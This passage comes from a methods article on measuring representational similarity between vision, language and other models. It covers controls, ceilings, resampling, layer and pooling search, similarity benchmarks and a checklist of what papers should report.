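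Ceilings can also reveal poor inputs. On generated captions for the 1,024 Wikipedia images, Koepke and colleagues found that RSA scores between language models ranged from 0.92 to 0.99. On the original captions, two language models from different families scored only 0.75. Both models received the same text, so the drop suggests that the original captions, many of them terse, give models less content to represent similarly. Longer captions also raised RSA between vision and language models from 0.48 to 0.64.

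The choice of ceiling can change the conclusion. On ImageNet, RSA was about 0.95 between vision models of the same family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and its successor, DINOv3. A vision–language score of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling and 67% of the second. Papers should therefore report the ceiling score and the pair of models used to compute it, not just a percentage.

| Control | Problem it can reveal | Problem it cannot reveal |
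|---|---|---|
| Shuffled pairs | Chance similarity from few inputs, wide models or a search over settings | Similarity due only to categories, raw inputs or text length |
| Shuffling within categories or length bands | Similarity due only to those categories or lengths | Similarity due to a property nobody grouped by |
| Untrained networks | Similarity due to architecture and raw inputs | Similarity due to a shortcut that both models learned |
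| Retrained copies | Low scores caused by noisy inputs or a strict measure | Biases that all the copies share |
| Pairs of models for one modality | Low scores between modalities that the inputs or measure would cause anyway | High ceilings that come from giving both models identical inputs |
| Several probe sets | Results that hold for only one kind of input | Biases common to all the sets |
| Several pooling rules | Results that hold for only one kind of summary | Differences between tokens that every rule removes |
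| Resampling | Differences no larger than sampling error | Errors that recur in every sample |

Regression on raw inputs or on token counts belongs beside the grouped shuffles, since it too works only for properties that somebody has measured.

### Inputs and models as sources of variation

Bootstrapping the inputs shows how much a score would change with another sample of the same kind, but not how much a conclusion would change with other models. This matters because most claims about convergence are meant to apply to models in general.

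Standard errors calculated over pairs of models can be too small, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Wu and Khosla, for example, plot standard errors calculated over pairs. Sixteen models form 120 pairs, and each model appears in 15 of them. If every pair's score were the sum of one contribution from each of its two models, the true standard error of the average would be nearly four times as large as the one calculated by treating the 120 pairs as independent. Resampling whole models, with all their pairs, avoids this problem. The 204 vision–language pairs in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* need the same treatment, since they come from only 29 models.

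Testing many pairs also produces some false positives. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the pairs declared similar.

Even the sign of a result can depend on which models a study includes. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to older language models, using text prediction as the measure of ability, and it explained 49% of the variation among newer ones. When they tested 25 recent models without further training for chat or reasoning, and 20 with it, the line predicted worse than each group's own average. Part of this change could be because a narrower group has less variation to explain, but the 49% still describes one particular mixture of models.

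### A small crossed design

In a crossed design, the researcher measures every pair of models on every probe set with every pooling rule. The smallest useful version has two pairs, two probe sets and two rules. This example uses invented debiased CKA scores to compare model A's similarity to model B with its similarity to model C.

| | News, mean | Medical, mean | News, last token | Medical, last token |
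|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| A and C | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Difference | +0.10 | +0.09 | −0.12 | −0.13 |
| Ceiling (A and a retrained copy) | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

Suppose the standard error of each difference is 0.02. Under mean pooling, B is closer to A on both news and medical text, although both scores are about 0.20 lower on medical text. Changing the pooling reverses the ranking on both kinds of text, by much more than sampling error. A study that tested ten more kinds of text with only mean pooling could have reported a robust ranking and missed the reversal.

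B is more similar to A when representations are averaged over a whole text, while C is more similar to A when only the final token's representation is used. Averaging over the table hides this, because the average difference of −0.015 makes B and C look equally similar to A. Which of the two findings matters depends on what the comparison is for.

On news, switching from mean to last-token pooling lowers the score between A and C from 0.60 to 0.52. The ceiling, which is the score between A and its retrained copy, falls further, from 0.90 to 0.65, so the score between A and C rises from 67% to 80% of the ceiling. Dividing by the ceiling cannot remove the reversal between B and C, because it divides both scores in a column by the same number.

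With more than two pairs, a researcher can compute the rank correlation between columns. If correlations were high between probe sets and low between pooling rules, the pattern would match the one in this table.

### Four studies of convergence

Four of the studies in the dispute over convergence differ in nearly every setting.

| | Huh and colleagues | *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* | Koepke and colleagues | Wu and Khosla |
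|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models compared | Vision with language, vision with vision | Vision with language, video with language | Vision, video and audio with language | Language with language |
| Inputs | Wikipedia images and captions, photographs of places | The same Wikipedia items, videos with text | The same Wikipedia items, web images, ImageNet | Web sentences and controlled sentences |
| Number of inputs | 1,024 (places: 1,000) | 1,024 for images | 1,024 inputs, galleries of up to 15 million | 10,000 from each web collection, fewer in controlled sets |
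| *k* | 10 | 10 in the main comparison | 1, 10 and 1% of the gallery | 50 to 2,000, and all pairs |
| Pooling | Class token, mean | Class token, mean | Class token, mean | Mean |
| Layers | Best pair | Best pair | Best pair at 1,024 items, chosen again as a check | Penultimate |
| Correction for chance | None in the main score | Null calibration, including the layer search | None for the main mutual kNN scores, null calibration for RSA and CKA on ImageNet | None |

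Wu and Khosla's findings are compatible with those of *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. Wu and Khosla find that language models agree more on the arrangement of all sentences than on the order of distances among close ones. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* finds that agreement rises with ability for near neighbours but not for the overall arrangement. Both can be true because the first finding compares levels of agreement and the second describes how agreement changes with ability, as Wu and Khosla themselves point out. They also warn that absolute RSA values are not necessarily comparable even between their own experiments, since each uses its own sentences and models.

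The text partly explains the gap between RSA scores of about 0.95 and 0.53 for language models. Replacing generated captions with original Wikipedia captions lowered the score for one pair of models to 0.75, a drop of about half the gap. Text length is unlikely to be the main reason, because scores were also high for single-sentence generated captions. The rest of the gap could come from the models, since half of Wu and Khosla's are BERT-style encoders, or from the layers, since Koepke and colleagues searched for the best ones. Running Wu and Khosla's 16 models on the generated captions would separate the effect of the text from the effects of the models and layers.

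Koepke and colleagues agree with *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* about what happens with 1,024 items and *k* = 10, but not about whether to call those neighbours local. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* points out that matching the whole arrangement also preserves neighbourhoods, but not the reverse. Its hypothesis is therefore weaker than that of Huh and colleagues, and Koepke and colleagues' results at finer levels count more against the Huh hypothesis.

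Findings conflict on the global trend. Koepke and colleagues null-calibrated RSA and CKA between DINOv2 models and 19 language models that Huh and colleagues had used, and calculated how much of the variation is explained by ability.

| Measure | Ability measured by text prediction | Ability measured by common-sense completion |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual kNN, uncorrected | 73% | 75% |
| RSA, calibrated | 69% | 60% |
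| Linear CKA, calibrated | 32% | 21% |

The CKA figures fit the correlation of 0.45 in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which corresponds to 20% of the variation. The paper also concludes that convergence on global measures largely disappears after calibration, but the RSA figures do not fit this conclusion. RSA is a global measure because it uses all pairs of inputs, and it keeps a trend almost as strong as that of mutual kNN. Model width is unlikely to cause this trend. Shuffling makes any pair of inputs in one model equally likely to be matched with any pair in the other, so the average RSA after shuffling is 0 at any width.

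Koepke and colleagues argue that the near-neighbour agreement that survives calibration and the global agreement that vanishes both reflect the same coarse overlap. If so, the trend with ability should behave the same way for local and global measures. It nearly does for RSA, but not for CKA and Procrustes similarity, whose correlations with ability fell to 0.45 and 0.39. The split may therefore depend more on whether a measure uses only ranks or is dominated by a few large directions than on whether it is local or global.

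The conflict is not settled, because the two studies used different sets of language models and Koepke and colleagues used only DINOv2 on the vision side. Computing calibrated RSA for all 204 pairs would test it directly. Either way, the RSA trend does not continue in newer language models. On all six measures of ability, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' RSA less accurately than the newer models' average did.

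### Choosing the setting with the best score

Researchers rarely know in advance which layer or pooling rule to use, so many try them all and report the best result. Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) did this in *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, and they describe the consequences. They compared 15 language and vision–language models with fMRI recordings from 17 people, who saw 180 concepts as sentences, word clouds or labelled pictures.

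One experiment used ridge regression to predict brain activity from each model's vectors. It tested every layer with mean and last-token pooling, and for one model also first-token pooling. It reported only the layer and pooling rule that gave the best predictions for each model, brain region and type of stimulus. The strength of the regression penalty was tuned on training data alone, but the layer and pooling rule were chosen using the same held-out scores that were reported, so those scores partly reflect luck.

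Bigger models usually have more layers, which gives them more opportunities to get a high similarity score by chance. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers and the largest has 48, so two pooling rules give about 24 and 96 combinations of layer and pooling rule.

Searching for each model's best layer and pooling rule can also hide real differences between models. One model might predict brain activity well from almost any layer, and another from only one layer with one pooling rule, yet their best scores could be equal. Ryskina and colleagues saw no strong differences between individual models in this experiment. They attribute this to their flexible procedure, which gets the best performance from each model but obscures how the models differ.

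They then ran RSA and again reported each model's best setting. For the baseline, they shuffled the concepts in the brain data and selected the best layer separately. All models scored significantly above this baseline, which is good evidence that the similarity exceeds chance, but the baseline cannot make comparisons between models fair. Contrary to earlier work, RSA scores did not rise with model size or instruction tuning. Because the comparison used each model's best setting, this is weak evidence that no such trend exists when the layer and pooling are fixed.

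The main conclusion is safer because it compares brain regions, which all went through the same search. Language models predicted activity better in regions that respond consistently to a concept across sentences, word clouds and pictures (the correlation was 0.79 for sentences). Luck probably raises scores most where the real signal is weakest, so the search would tend to weaken this correlation rather than create it.

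Choosing the best pooling rule separately for each pair of models can also mislead. In the crossed design, choosing the rule with the highest score on news gives 0.70 for A and B and 0.60 for A and C, both under mean pooling, so the report no longer shows the reversal. Choosing the rule with the highest share of the ceiling instead gives 78% for A and B under mean pooling and 80% for A and C under last-token pooling. A and C now rank higher, but the two percentages describe different kinds of summary.

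Choosing the layer and pooling rule on half of the inputs and reporting the score on the other half removes most of the bias from picking a setting that scored well by chance. Two models can still end up with different pooling rules. Fixing one rule for all models in advance prevents that, but the rule may suit some models badly. Publishing the scores for all layers and rules lets readers see both problems.

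### Whether a better measure would be enough

A better formula might make scores less dependent on the set-up. In 2021, popular measures disagreed even about whether networks that differ only in their random seed learn similar representations. Ding and colleagues argued that year that a good measure should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and ignore other changes.

CKA was not sensitive enough to the deletion of components from BERT. Projection-weighted CCA, which finds maximally correlated directions in two representations and takes a weighted average of their correlations, detected the deletion earlier than CKA, after about 55% of the components were gone. But it was too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models with different seeds than between the seventh layer of one model and any other layer in that model.

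They then built a benchmark of 30,480 examples. For each representation, they computed its distance from a reference representation and the difference between the two in a functional score, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier. They then calculated the rank correlation between the distances and the score differences. Procrustes distance performed consistently well. But on one set of models, chosen to test whether similarity predicts accuracy on unfamiliar data, no measure did significantly better than chance.

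Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *ReSi*, extended this approach to 24 measures, 14 network architectures and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Two of the benchmark's six tests check whether similarity tracks differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four use models with a known relationship:

- Networks trained on labels randomised to the same degree should resemble one another more than networks trained on labels randomised to a different degree.
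- Networks that learned to rely on the same planted shortcut should be more alike than networks that did not.
- The same should hold for networks trained with the same amount of altered training data.
- Within a network, layers close together should be more similar than layers far apart.

These tests can help a researcher choose a measure, but the set-up still matters. Klabunde and colleagues note that similarity has no general ground truth, because models can differ in accuracy, robustness, reliance on texture or shape, and much else. They also vary the inputs and pooling in their tests. Every kind of data has at least two datasets, and they test the language models with both mean pooling and the vector of the token used for classification. In the shortcut test, the probe inputs contain randomly assigned shortcuts. Without these, a measure might have nothing to detect.

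The limit applies to any similarity measure, because a measure receives only the two representation matrices. In the dog-and-car example, a probe set of dogs makes the class axis constant in both models. The same two matrices could come from models that represent cars similarly or differently, and no measure could distinguish these cases. Mean pooling likewise removes differences that cancel in the average. A better measure can reduce the number of corrections needed, as debiased CKA does for small probe sets, but it cannot recover information that the inputs or the pooling left out.

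### What a paper should report

Other researchers can reuse a similarity score if the paper gives the following:

- The claim, and for a trend, both the slope and the correlation.
- The exact inputs, with identifiers, how they were selected, how duplicates were removed, the mix of categories and, for text, the distribution of token counts under each tokeniser.
- The number of inputs, and for nearest-neighbour scores *k*, the size of the gallery and whether the scored inputs are a fixed subset of it.
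- The exact version of each model, its width, and the effective dimension of the representations.
- The layers, how they were chosen, and how many combinations the search covered.
- The pooling rule for each model, any prompt, and the treatment of padding, start markers, chat markers and outlier tokens.
- All centring, scaling and clipping, in the order applied.
- The formula and estimator, since "CKA" and "RSA" each cover several versions.
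- The uncorrected score next to the corrected one, with the floor and ceiling measured under the same set-up.
- The scores for every probe set and pooling rule tested, including those that contradict the main result.
- The spread, and whether it comes from resampling inputs, models or training seeds.
- The code and the pooled vectors. For 10,000 inputs and a width of 4,096, one layer takes about 82 megabytes at 16-bit precision. Keeping every token's vector takes 100 times as much for texts of 100 tokens, so saving the vectors under two or three pooling rules is a cheap alternative.
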